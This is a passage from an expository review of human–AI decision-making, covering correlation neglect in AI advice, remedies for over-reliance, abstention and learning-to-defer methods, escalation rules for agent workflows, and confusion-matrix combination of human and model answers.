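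Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, place this mistake in a general account of AI advice. They prove that

benefit of assistance = marginal value of the AI's information − penalty for misuse

The benefit is the fall in the person's expected loss. The marginal value is how much the loss would fall if an ideal reasoner added the AI's information to what the person already knew. The penalty measures how far the person's actual answers are from the ideal ones. The equation holds exactly for a family of losses that includes the Brier score.

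In the doctor's case, the marginal value is zero because an ideal reasoner would stay at 0.7. The penalty is the squared difference between 0.84 and 0.7, about 0.02. Her expected Brier score therefore worsens from 0.21 to 0.23, even though the model's report was perfectly calibrated.

The model's marginal value can also be much greater than its own performance would suggest. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A single flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%. If the two use independent evidence, flags from both raise it to 83.1%, which could justify a treatment that neither flag would justify alone.

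### Impairment, complementarity and automation

To find out when advice helps, Amin and colleagues model evidence as a pool of small cues, some of which the person has and some of which the AI has. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The task is to estimate a number, with squared error as the loss. Each source has a precision, which is one divided by the variance of its errors. Write τ₀ for the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H for the person's evidence and τ_A for the AI's. The expected losses are:

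- person alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_H)
- AI alone: 1/(τ₀ + τ_A)
- person with AI, neglecting the overlap: 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Without overlap, the assisted person's loss would be just 1/T, and treating the sources as independent would be correct. The extra term comes from both the lack of new information and the double counting.

Suppose τ₀ and τ_H are both 1, and the person already has two-thirds of the AI's cues. The best arrangement then changes as the AI improves:

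| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | **0.50** | 0.77 | 0.51 | Impairment |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | **0.48** | Complementarity |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | **0.42** | 0.46 | Automation |

A weak AI makes the person's decisions worse because it repeats more information than it adds. An AI about as good as the person produces complementarity, meaning the two together do better than either alone. A strong AI does better alone, because the person counts twice the information they both have and makes a good estimate worse.

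The overlap determines which regimes can occur. If the person has less than half of the AI's cues, even a weak AI helps and there is no impairment. With the precisions above, there is no complementarity once the overlap exceeds three-quarters, and the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that as AI improves, automation eventually outperforms people assisted by AI, unless people also get better at using it. This result follows from the double counting, because an ideal reasoner could never do worse with the AI's information than without it. The comparison is also based on accuracy alone, and a hospital may want a doctor to decide for legal or ethical reasons. Since redundant advice is worth little, developers could train a model to predict what doctors tend to miss, which might help a team more than an equal effort to raise the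 model's own accuracy.

### Adding trust

People who double-count evidence may also distrust the AI, and the two errors can partly cancel. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, added trust to the framework and applied it to yes-or-no decisions. In their model, a person who completely neglects the overlap multiplies the AI's log-odds by a trust factor, β, and adds the result to their own. If the person and the AI both report 0.7, full trust (β = 1) gives a combined probability of 0.84, while β = 0.5 gives 0.78, which is closer to the correct 0.7.

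Low trust therefore protects people from a weak, redundant AI. At full trust, impairment is possible whenever the overlap is above 0.5, while at half trust the overlap must be above 0.75. But low trust also wastes good advice. When the overlap is 0.5, the AI alone outperforms a fully trusting person it advises once its capability is 1.62 times the person's, and a half-trusting person once it is 1.41 times. So teaching everyone to trust an AI fully is not always the best policy, even if the AI's stated confidence is accurate.

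Kong and colleagues then estimated these quantities from ChatBench, a dataset in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions, saw a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b, and answered again. Their sample contained 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers. Accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with AI help, although the workers gave the AI only about 29% of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. GPT-4o alone was right 88.4% of the time and the workers it helped were right 85.1% of the time, which places this case in the automation regime. Workers helped by Llama were about as accurate as Llama alone.

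The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the two answers using only the worker's confidence and the AI's accuracy on that question. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points with GPT-4o but lowered it by 1.4 points with Llama. The workers had read the AI's responses, which the rule did not use, and could apparently spot some of Llama's bad reasoning.

These data provide little evidence about impairment because the estimated overlap, 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama, was far below the level at which the theory predicts harm. The data rule out complete correlation neglect but do not show how much of the overlap the workers noticed. A stronger test would use experts who study the same evidence as the AI, such as radiologists reading the same X-ray.

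### Does the person become a rubber stamp?

Berger and colleagues warn that people may default to an AI's suggestions, particularly under time pressure or when they know that it usually outperforms them, and may then lose the skill they need to overrule it. If so, the person has the final say only formally. This is not inevitable, since people in their own data rejected most of the advice that contradicted them, but the mammogram experiment shows how far people can defer to an AI.

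People with experience of AI often say that they intend to check it. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati, 2026) describes a study in which 56 people, mostly computer science and engineering students, answered questions about short videos and inspected responses presented as an AI's. After each response, they chose how they would use the AI for a similar task in future. Across 392 trials, they chose to use it with verification 230 times (58.7%), reject it 114 times (29.1%) and delegate fully 48 times (12.2%). Even when they reported high trust, they chose to keep some control in 79% of trials. Their willingness to delegate increased over the seven videos, though the design could not separate the effects of growing familiarity and fatigue.

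These were only intentions. Nobody had to do the verification, and the choice had no effect on the next task. Chiatti and colleagues propose instead recording "enacted delegation traces", which show how much of a task people hand over, what they check, and whether they take back control after an error. They have not yet tested this method. In such a record, rubber-stamping would appear as broad delegation with almost no checking, whatever the person had said beforehand.

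Skipping the check can be a rational choice. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, suppose that a correct answer earns a reward r, a wrong one costs a penalty q, and working out the answer oneself takes effort worth c. A person who wants the highest expected payoff accepts the AI's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − c/(r + q)

where P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the person are right. If r and q are both 1 and c is 0.2, a doctor who would be right 85% of the time should accept advice that is right only 75% of the time. She understands perfectly well that she is more accurate, but the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to her. It may well be worth it to the patient.

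### Remedies for poor reliance

Explanations, the most obvious remedy for over-reliance on advice, have had disappointing results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but over-reliance was lower when sources were cited or when the wrong explanations were visibly inconsistent.

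Cognitive forcing functions instead make people slow down and think, for example by requiring a first judgement or a reason why the AI might be wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists them among the interventions with positive effects in experiments. However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the versions that reduced over-reliance most were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* also reports that three cognitive forcing functions did not reduce bias from AI recommendations in a study of psychiatric violence-risk decisions with 373 participants.

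A remedy for over-reliance may also change how often people follow advice without improving their judgement of when to follow it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person experiment that tested three remedies: a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced over-reliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not improve appropriate reliance, which means following good advice and rejecting bad advice.

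In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% to 66.9% when participants received explanations and separate advice for each type of input. They improved because they followed the AI more often, not because they got better at recognizing its errors. The AI was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done even better if they had always followed it.

Paying for accuracy helps somewhat. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid 10 cents for each right answer and deducted 10 cents for each wrong one, participants asked for the misleading advice less often. In the experiment with automatic advice, accuracy doubled from 7% to 14%, but participants still declined only 7% of the questions, compared with 39% without AI.

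Holstein and colleagues tried rewarding independent effort. Their 180 participants had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, they could accept the AI's label or classify it themselves. One group earned 6 pence per correct answer. A second earned 3 pence per correct answer, plus a 3 pence bonus for each image they classified correctly themselves. A third also earned 3 pence per correct answer, but could receive a 6 pence bonus only on images where the AI's confidence was low.

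| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's label without solving | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

The bonus on every image mostly encouraged people to game the system. They often chose to "solve" an image and then entered the AI's label anyway to collect the money. The targeted bonus raised accuracy where human judgement was most useful, but it raised overall accuracy by only one percentage point. Participants also completed fewer images, reported more mental effort, and became less willing to accept the AI's label on images where the AI was more accurate.

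The targeted bonus works only if the AI's confidence shows which cases a person is likely to judge better than the AI. A clinic with that information could skip the bonus, send those cases to a doctor and let the model decide the rest.

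## Triage: abstaining, deferring and dividing the cases

Triage depends on its router, the rule or model that decides who handles each case. The simplest routers use only the AI's confidence. Better ones also estimate how likely the person is to be right, which is harder because it requires records of the person's answers.

### Chow's rule

In 1970 C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should decline to answer. Suppose every error has a loss of 1 and abstaining has a fixed loss, c. If the model gives its top class a probability of p, answering has an expected loss of 1 − p. The model should therefore abstain when 1 − p is greater than c, that is, when p is below 1 − c. If c is 0.2, it should abstain when p is below 0.8.

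The loss assigned to abstaining represents the consequences of giving no answer, such as a delay or another test. If it is 0.5 or more, a model with two classes should never abstain, because its top probability is always at least 0.5. The rule also relies on the model's probabilities being calibrated. If the loss for abstaining is 0.2, an overconfident model that reports 0.85 on cases it gets right only 70% of the time answers them, at an expected loss of 0.3 each.

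It is often hard to choose a penalty for abstaining. Selective classification instead limits how often the model may abstain. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) distinguishes this method from Chow's approach. An engineer who wants the model to answer 90% of cases, known as 90% coverage, can rank a separate set of cases by the model's confidence and place the threshold just above the bottom 10%.

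### Why abstention is not deferral

Chow's cost is the same for every case, but people find some cases much harder than others. Suppose a model is 60% sure of its answer, and the person who would receive the case is right on only 55% of cases like it. With a cost of 0.2, Chow's rule tells the model to abstain. The model should keep the case, because handing it over would replace a poor answer with a slightly worse one. The opposite mistake is also possible, when a model keeps a case because it is confident even though the person would do better still:

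| Model's chance of being right | Person's chance of being right | Chow's rule with c = 0.2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 55% | Abstain | Model keeps the case |
| 60% | 90% | Abstain | Person decides |
| 90% | 97% | Answer | Person decides |
| 95% | 80% | Answer | Model keeps the case |

In 2018, Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer, a method of training a model to take the person's accuracy into account. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) summarises their argument that people may be just as inaccurate as the model on the cases where it is least certain, and that their time may be better spent on cases where the model is fairly confident but they can outperform it.

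The two rules agree if the person is equally accurate on every kind of case. For example, deferring to a doctor who is right 80% of the time on every kind of case has an expected loss of 0.2, so the best choice is the one Chow's rule gives with c = 0.2. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (Mao, 2025) treats abstention as the special case of deferral with one expert and a constant cost.

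### The deferral loss and the best rule

Let h(x) be the model's answer to case x, m the person's answer and y the truth. The router's choice, r(x), is 0 if the model keeps the case and 1 if the person receives it. The deferral loss is the team's error rate:

L(h, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over cases. Each case adds either the model's error or the person's error.

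Because each case contributes separately, the average is lowest when every case goes to the party with the lower expected loss. If the model keeps case x and gives its most probable answer, the expected loss is 1 − maxₖ P(y = k | x). If the person decides, it is 1 − P(m = y | x). The router should therefore hand over the case when

P(m = y | x) > maxₖ P(y = k | x)

The person may have information that the router lacks, such as that a mole has grown. The router can't use that fact directly, but it can learn from past cases that doctors do unusually well on a certain type of lesion.

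When some errors are worse than others, the router should compare expected losses instead of chances of being right. With the earlier losses of 10 for a missed melanoma and 1 for a false alarm, suppose the model gives a lesion a 5% probability of melanoma. Its best answer is "benign", with an expected loss of 0.5. On lesions like this, a doctor misses 30% of melanomas and raises a false alarm on 10% of benign moles, for an expected loss of about 0.25. The doctor should decide, even though the model is 95% likely to be right and the doctor only 89%. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, criticise earlier research on deferral for neglecting that some errors are worse than others.

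### The running example, and a limit on human time

In the invented example, the model alone gets 85 of the 100 images right. Suppose the router sends 20 images to the doctor, who gets 13 right. The model would have got 8 of them right. The model gets 77 of the other 80 right, so the team gets 90 of the 100 right.

The doctor is right on 65% of the images she receives, compared with 80% overall, but the model would have been right on only 40% of them. This is low because a calibrated model with two classes should be right about half the time even on its least confident cases. Its score of 8 out of 20 reflects either bad luck or a weakness that its confidence does not reveal. A perfect router would reach the ceiling of 95 by handing over the 10 images on which only the doctor is right. A router that picked 20 images at random would average 84, which is worse than using no router.

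The extra 5 correct answers require 20 readings by a doctor. If each reading carries a penalty of c correct answers, the router should hand over a case only when the person's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than c. A fixed limit on human time has the same effect. The router ranks cases by how much the person would improve on the model and hands them over from the top until the time runs out. Suppose the doctor gets 7 of the first 10 images right where the model would get 3, and 6 of the next 10 where the model would get 5. If she has time for only 10 images, she should receive the first group. The team then scores 89. The limit has raised the required improvement, so the model keeps the second group even though she would have done slightly better on it.

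Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, set such a budget for deciding whether wildlife photographs from the Serengeti contained an animal. Their router handed people the images whose model score fell between two thresholds. They used a grid search to find the pair of thresholds that gave the highest accuracy without exceeding a cap on the share handed over. The model was right on 97.2% of images and individual volunteers on 96.1%, while a perfect router would have reached 99.4%. Bondi and colleagues chose to hand over about 1% of images, which they estimated would take people at most 3 hours a month, compared with about 302 hours to look at every image.

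### Training a model to defer

The best rule uses two probabilities that have to be estimated. One approach is to train a classifier on the true answers and another model to predict whether the person will be right, then compare the two models' estimates. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then cannot adapt to the person's strengths. They wanted to train the classifier and router together, but the deferral loss is an error count, which is computationally hard to minimise directly. A small change in the model's parameters also usually leaves the count unchanged, so the training algorithm has no gradient to follow.

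Their solution is to treat "defer" as an extra class. For melanoma, the model produces three scores, for "malignant", "benign" and "defer", and a standard formula called the softmax turns them into positive shares, q, that add up to 1. The highest share determines what happens to the case. In place of the error count, training minimises a surrogate loss:

loss = −log q_y − 1{m = y} · log q_defer

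The term −log q_y is the cross-entropy loss used to train ordinary classifiers, and it falls as the share of the true class, q_y, rises. The other term applies only if the person answered this training case correctly, and it falls as the share of "defer" rises. Since the shares add up to 1, the true class and "defer" compete whenever the person was right. When the person was wrong, training pushes the "defer" share down.

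Suppose the shares are 0.5 for "malignant", 0.2 for "benign" and 0.3 for "defer", and the lesion is malignant. If the doctor missed it, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If she recognised it, the loss also includes −log 0.3, or about 1.20, which gives 0.69 + 1.20 = 1.89. Training can then reduce the loss by raising either the "malignant" share or the "defer" share.

With enough data, these pressures make the shares proportional to the two probabilities in the best rule. If "malignant" has a 60% probability and the doctor is right on 55% of similar cases, the shares for "malignant", "benign" and "defer" are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55, each divided by 1.55. "Malignant" has the largest share, so the model keeps the case. If the doctor were right 70% of the time, "defer" would have the largest share.

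### What consistency guarantees

Mozannar and Sontag prove that their surrogate is consistent, meaning that if training minimised it perfectly over all possible functions, the resulting decisions would also minimise the deferral loss. An inconsistent surrogate can lead to the wrong decisions even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model.

Consistency guarantees little when models are limited, as real ones are. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of cases and a classifier that can draw only a straight boundary between classes. The expert is perfect on the larger group. A classifier trained on all the cases fits neither group well. The best arrangement is for the classifier to learn the smaller group and the router to send the larger one to the expert. Training the classifier and router together is supposed to find such arrangements, but does not always succeed. Mao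 describes a 2023 proof that minimising this surrogate may fail to find an allowed combination of classifier and router that makes no errors, even when one exists. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) notes that several extensions to more than one expert have the same defect.

Leitão and colleagues, using the example of online fraud, point out that a specialised classifier is also useless on the cases it has learned to leave to people. If the fraud analysts are away, the model has to decide those cases anyway, and it cannot give the analysts a useful second opinion when they are present. Training the classifier on all cases and then fitting a router to it avoids this problem, but the classifier is then not trained to be especially accurate where people are weak.

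Another difficulty is that training the surrogate requires a record of whether the person was right on each case. A company whose analysts review only the hardest 5% of purchases has no human answers for the other 95%, and Leitão and colleagues warn that the answers it does have are a poor guide to how analysts would handle ordinary purchases.

### Several experts

With several experts, the best rule compares the model's top probability with the chance that the best expert for that case is right. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that the obvious way to learn this rule, adding one "defer" class for each expert, can train badly even when the surrogate loss is consistent.

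The trouble comes from making all the classes and experts share one total. In the direct extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss, every expert who was right adds another term, so a case that five doctors got right has six times the weight of a case that none got right. Adding a second, identical doctor changes the weights, although it doesn't change the best decision for any patient. An alternative surrogate rewards only the highest-scoring expert among those who were right. That stops the weights from growing but pushes down the scores of the other experts who were right, so a specialist in a rare disease who starts with a slightly lower score than a generalist may never catch up.

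Montreuil and colleagues instead use a decoupled surrogate. One part of the model estimates the probability of each class, and another estimates, separately for each expert, the probability that the expert will be right. The estimates no longer compete during training, and the router compares them only when it chooses. On a dataset of clothing images, the decoupled version did better than the direct extension in all 36 matched comparisons.

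Choosing the best expert for each case separately can be a poor way to divide work among a team. Suppose analyst A is right 95% of the time on each of two fraud alerts, while analyst B is right 90% of the time on one and 60% on the other. If A has time for only one alert, A should take the one B is more likely to get wrong. A router that considers the alerts one at a time might give A the other one.

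Alves and colleagues handle this by estimating each analyst's chance of being right on each case, then choosing all the assignments together, subject to a limit on each person's workload. They can change the limits from day to day without retraining the models, and training requires only one analyst's answer per case. In fraud-detection tests, the method reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but the nine analysts were simulated, so the tests don't show how real analysts would respond to the cases they received.

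A budget can also limit expert queries during training. In *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025) consult at most one expert on each training case. Their algorithm picks an expert at random and is more likely to request an answer when the routers still under consideration disagree about that expert. To correct for this uneven sampling, it gives more weight to answers it was less likely to request. The resulting routers were as accurate as those trained with every expert's answer, but training them took less than 40% of the queries. The method saves expert time during training but does not limit how many cases the router hands over after deployment.

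### Experts who come, go and get tired

Most deferral methods assume a fixed team whose accuracy never changes. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. In its setting, cases arrive one at a time, the available experts vary, and an expert's accuracy can drift. The router receives feedback only on whether the party it chose was right. If it sends a case to Dr A, it gets no information about what Dr B or the model would have answered.

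The router must therefore sometimes choose at random, or it might never detect that an expert it has stopped using has improved. Dang and colleagues measure its performance by regret, the difference between its total loss and that of the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. Under their assumptions, regret over T cases grows no faster than T^(2/3). The bound on average regret per case therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes eight times as many cases. In a hospital, random choices would also mean sending some patients to a party that the router predicts will do worse, which could be hard to justify.

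Handing over more cases can change an expert's accuracy. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as the workload accumulates. A router that allows for this might keep a case it would otherwise hand over, so that the person is less tired for a harder one later. The people in the experiments were simulated too, with starting accuracies between 70% and 90%.

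### Choosing what the expert sees

A router can also choose what information to send with a case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies routers that select an expert and a source of information together, before seeing what the source contains. Each source has a fee, and the router can also choose no source. For each expert, the best rule finds the option with the lowest expected loss plus fee, then chooses the expert with the lowest total.

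The best expert for a case can depend on whether the router retrieves extra information. Suppose Dr A is wrong on 30% of a certain kind of image, but only 15% if she has the patient's history, and retrieving it adds a penalty of 0.05 to the error rate. Dr B is wrong on 25% with or without the history. Dr B is better from the image alone, but with the history Dr A's total is 0.20, below Dr B's 0.25, so the router should retrieve it and send the case to her.

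Montreuil and colleagues prove that training this router by multiplying a loss for choosing the expert by a loss for choosing the source can give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, one expert has a penalty of 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while another has a penalty of 0.20 either way. The first expert is better, since the router doesn't have to obtain the information. But the combined loss scores the experts at 0.60 and 0.40 and selects the second, because it counts the first expert's penalty of 0.90 even though the router would never use that option.

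The choice of what information to pass on with a deferred case blurs the boundary between triage and assistance. A doctor who receives only the patient's history still decides alone, but if she receives the model's suggested diagnosis, the case becomes sequential cooperation. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) describes one such system, guided deferral, which hands over uncertain cases with guidance from a language model. In a pilot study, every participant was more accurate with the guidance than without it, and on average the guided participants also outperformed the model.

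### Releasing or escalating an agent's work

AI agents often produce an answer, check it and revise it several times before anyone sees it. A company using them must decide which answers to release without review and which to escalate to an expert. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study workflows in which a generator writes an answer and a verifier, usually another AI model, gives it feedback and a score between 0 and 1. The company sets a score threshold and a maximum number of rounds. It releases the first answer that reaches the threshold and escalates the task if none does within those rounds.

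A stricter threshold never increases the number of answers released, but does not always lower the error rate among them. Extra rounds can also let wrong answers through. On a set of difficult financial questions, 13.5% of the answers that scored at least 0.9 in the first round were wrong, compared with 24.7% of those that first reached 0.9 in a later round.

Cho and Sun therefore use experts to choose the rule before deployment. The company runs the workflow on pilot tasks, and experts grade the answers that the workflow would have released. For each combination of threshold and round limit, a statistical test calculates how likely so few errors would be if the true error rate were at the company's limit. With a limit of 5%, for example, a sample of 100 answers would contain at most one error only about 4% of the time. The tests are stricter when the company checks more combinations, because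 one of them might look safe by luck. Among the rules that pass, the company adopts the one that releases the most answers. If none passes, experts handle everything. The method guarantees, with a confidence chosen in advance, that the error rate among released answers is within the limit.

They tested this on questions about company financial reports, with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as the generator and gpt-6-luna as the verifier. After one round, 53.6% of the answers were right, and after ten rounds 88.7% were, so releasing everything would have broken the 5% limit. For comparison, they also tried rules that released an answer after several high scores in a row:

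| Release rule | Answers released | Errors among released answers |
|---|---|---|
| Three scores in a row of at least 0.90 | 86.9% | 8.2% |
| Five scores in a row of at least 0.95 | 76.9% | 5.7% |
| Three scores in a row of 1.00 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Chosen with 1,000 expert evaluations | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| Chosen with 5,000 expert evaluations | 24.2% | 1.2% |

The last two rows differ only in the number of evaluations. With 1,000 evaluations, the method approved no rule and escalated every task in 27 of 30 trials. With 5,000, it approved the same rule in 29 of the 30, one that allowed ten rounds and required a perfect score. The number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the safety margin, which is the gap between a rule's true error rate and the limit. In a simulation, a margin of five percentage points required 600 evaluations and a margin of one point required 16,300. Cho and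 Sun prove that no other method can avoid this growth.

This is closer to abstention than to deferral, because the rule does not take into account whether an expert would do better on the escalated task. The framework assumes that expert judgement defines a good answer. The case study used corrected benchmark answers in place of that judgement, so its results do not include the mistakes that tired or hurried reviewers would make.

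### Do people perform the same on deferred cases?

Deferred cases are often hard for both people and models. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024) gave experts only contract questions that a model had answered wrongly. The experts scored 34.2% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed answers and false ones. The model was wrong on 11.3% of the questions, so even a router that deferred exactly those questions would have brought the team to only 92.6%. A router can allow for this difficulty by estimating the person's accuracy on each case. It is harder to allow for people answering a case differently because they know or suspect that a model deferred it.

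Bondi and colleagues tested this with 198 online participants, who each looked at 80 wildlife photographs that the router had deferred. For each photograph, participants saw either a message saying that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, both, or neither. They were right 58.4% of the time when they saw neither and 61.9% when they saw only the deferral message. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the message led people to expect a difficult image and concentrate harder.

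Showing only the model's prediction had the opposite effect. Compared with showing nothing, it raised accuracy by 5.1 points on images where the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points where the model was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model's correct answers, so accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. The guided-deferral pilot found the reverse, though it gave people fuller guidance on a different task.

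A deferral message can also do harm. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, asked 259 clinicians to treat hospital patients, described in written cases, who had acute respiratory failure. An AI estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, each of which calls for a different treatment. For one group, the system withheld predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. The clinicians made every decision, so this was selective advice and not full triage, but it tests the same assumption. On the conditions where the AI's predictions were unreliable, the results were:

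| | No AI | All predictions shown | Unreliable predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions that were right | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the bad predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians still missed more needed treatments than they did without AI. The difference in overall accuracy (62% versus 55%) could be chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Some clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the AI had found nothing, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had, which suggests that training might help. However, the group that had used one also contained more physicians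 and older clinicians.

The mix of deferred cases can affect people even without a message. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that three common deferral methods defer rare classes far more often than common ones. In one chest X-ray dataset, about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred roughly 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

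Pesenti and colleagues then asked 226 people to classify 150 deferred images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. People who received mostly one class, whichever it was, were less accurate on that class than people who received a more even mixture. The researchers compare this to students changing correct answers on a multiple-choice exam because too many in a row are "B". That explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the participants were not experts. If it also applies to doctors, a dermatologist who receives a long run of melanomas might begin to doubt that some of them are melanomas.

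A modest change in the doctor's behaviour could remove much of the benefit of triage. In the running example, the team scores 90 because the doctor gets 13 of the 20 deferred images right. If she got only 10 right, the team would score 87, and with 8 right, it would do no better than the model alone. A clinic can guard against this by estimating her accuracy from images the router has sent her, rather than from her ordinary work. It would have to repeat the estimate whenever it moved the threshold, because that changes the mix of images she sees.

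## Joint decisions made by combining two answers

A combining rule can produce an answer that neither party gave, because two weak pieces of evidence may be strong together, whereas a router can only pass on one party's answer.

Suppose 20% of the lesions at a clinic are malignant, and a doctor and a model separately give one lesion a 0.4 probability of being malignant. If both kinds of error are equally bad, each of them would answer "benign", and so would any router that picks one of their answers. But if their evidence is independent, combining it gives a probability of 0.64, so the best answer is "malignant".

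The calculation uses odds. A probability of 0.2 is odds of 1 to 4, or 1/4, and a probability of 0.4 is odds of 2/3. Each party's evidence has therefore multiplied the odds by 2/3 ÷ 1/4 = 8/3. Applying both multipliers to the starting odds gives

1/4 × 8/3 × 8/3 = 16/9

Odds of 16 to 9 are a probability of 16/25, or 0.64. Averaging the two estimates would give 0.4, because an average doesn't account for both parties having moved up from 0.2.

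Counting lesions gives the same result. Of 1,000 lesions, 200 are malignant and 800 benign. The doctor looks for one sign and the model for another, and each sign appears on 80% of malignant lesions and 30% of benign ones. The doctor's sign therefore appears on 160 malignant and 240 benign lesions, so the proportion of lesions with that sign that are malignant is 160/400, or 0.4. Both signs appear on 128 malignant and 72 benign lesions, which raises the proportion to 128/200, or 0.64. Either party alone would call every lesion benign and be right 80% of the time. Calling the lesions with both signs malignant raises accuracy to 85.6%.

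These counts assume that the two signs are conditionally independent given the true class. Among malignant lesions, the doctor's sign must be equally common whether or not the model's sign is present, and the same must hold among benign lesions. If the doctor's and the model's answers were based on the same sign, the probability would still be 0.4, and multiplying would count the evidence twice. People also tend to double-count evidence when they use advice.

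### Weighing an answer by the person's record

Doctors usually give a diagnosis and not a probability. Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021), in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, get around this by using the person's record. The record takes the form of a confusion matrix, a table of how often the person gives each answer for each true class. If the person answers i, the combined probability of class j is

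P(j) = φᵢⱼ mⱼ / Σₖ φᵢₖ mₖ

Here mⱼ is the model's calibrated probability for class j, and φᵢⱼ is the share of class j cases for which the person answers i. Dividing by the sum over all classes makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the model gives a lesion a 0.3 probability of being malignant. The doctor, who recognises 80% of malignant lesions and wrongly calls 10% of benign ones malignant, calls this one malignant. The product for "malignant" is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the product for "benign" is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so the combined probability of malignancy is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.07), or about 0.77. If the doctor had answered "benign", the combined probability would be 0.06/(0.06 + 0.63), or about 0.09.

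This doctor's answer of "malignant" stands whenever the model's probability of malignancy is above 11%, and an answer of "benign" stands whenever it is below 82%. Otherwise, the model's answer is used. With only two classes, the final answer is always one that the doctor or the model gave, so the rule works like a router that sees both answers before choosing. The rule in the 0.64 example could do more than choose between the two answers because the doctor supplied a probability.

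With three or more classes, a plain diagnosis is enough to produce a new answer. Suppose the model favours a mole, the doctor answers "melanoma", and the doctor's record shows a tendency to mistake seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless growths, for melanomas:

| True class | Model's probability | Share the doctor calls "melanoma" | Product | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 0.50 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.05 |
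| Seborrhoeic keratosis | 0.40 | 30% | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Melanoma | 0.10 | 80% | 0.08 | 0.38 |

The most probable diagnosis is now a keratosis, which neither party proposed. A clinic that assigns a high loss to missed melanomas would still want a biopsy.

Kerrigan and colleagues tested the method on online workers' answers for two collections of photographs. In both, combining the answers produced fewer errors than people made alone, even though the model was less accurate than they were. On CIFAR-10H, people were wrong on 4.62% of images, the model on 6.10% and the combination on 2.85%. On ImageNet-16H, which contains distorted photographs, the error rates were 9.99%, 11.1% and 6.62%.

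### Estimating the matrix

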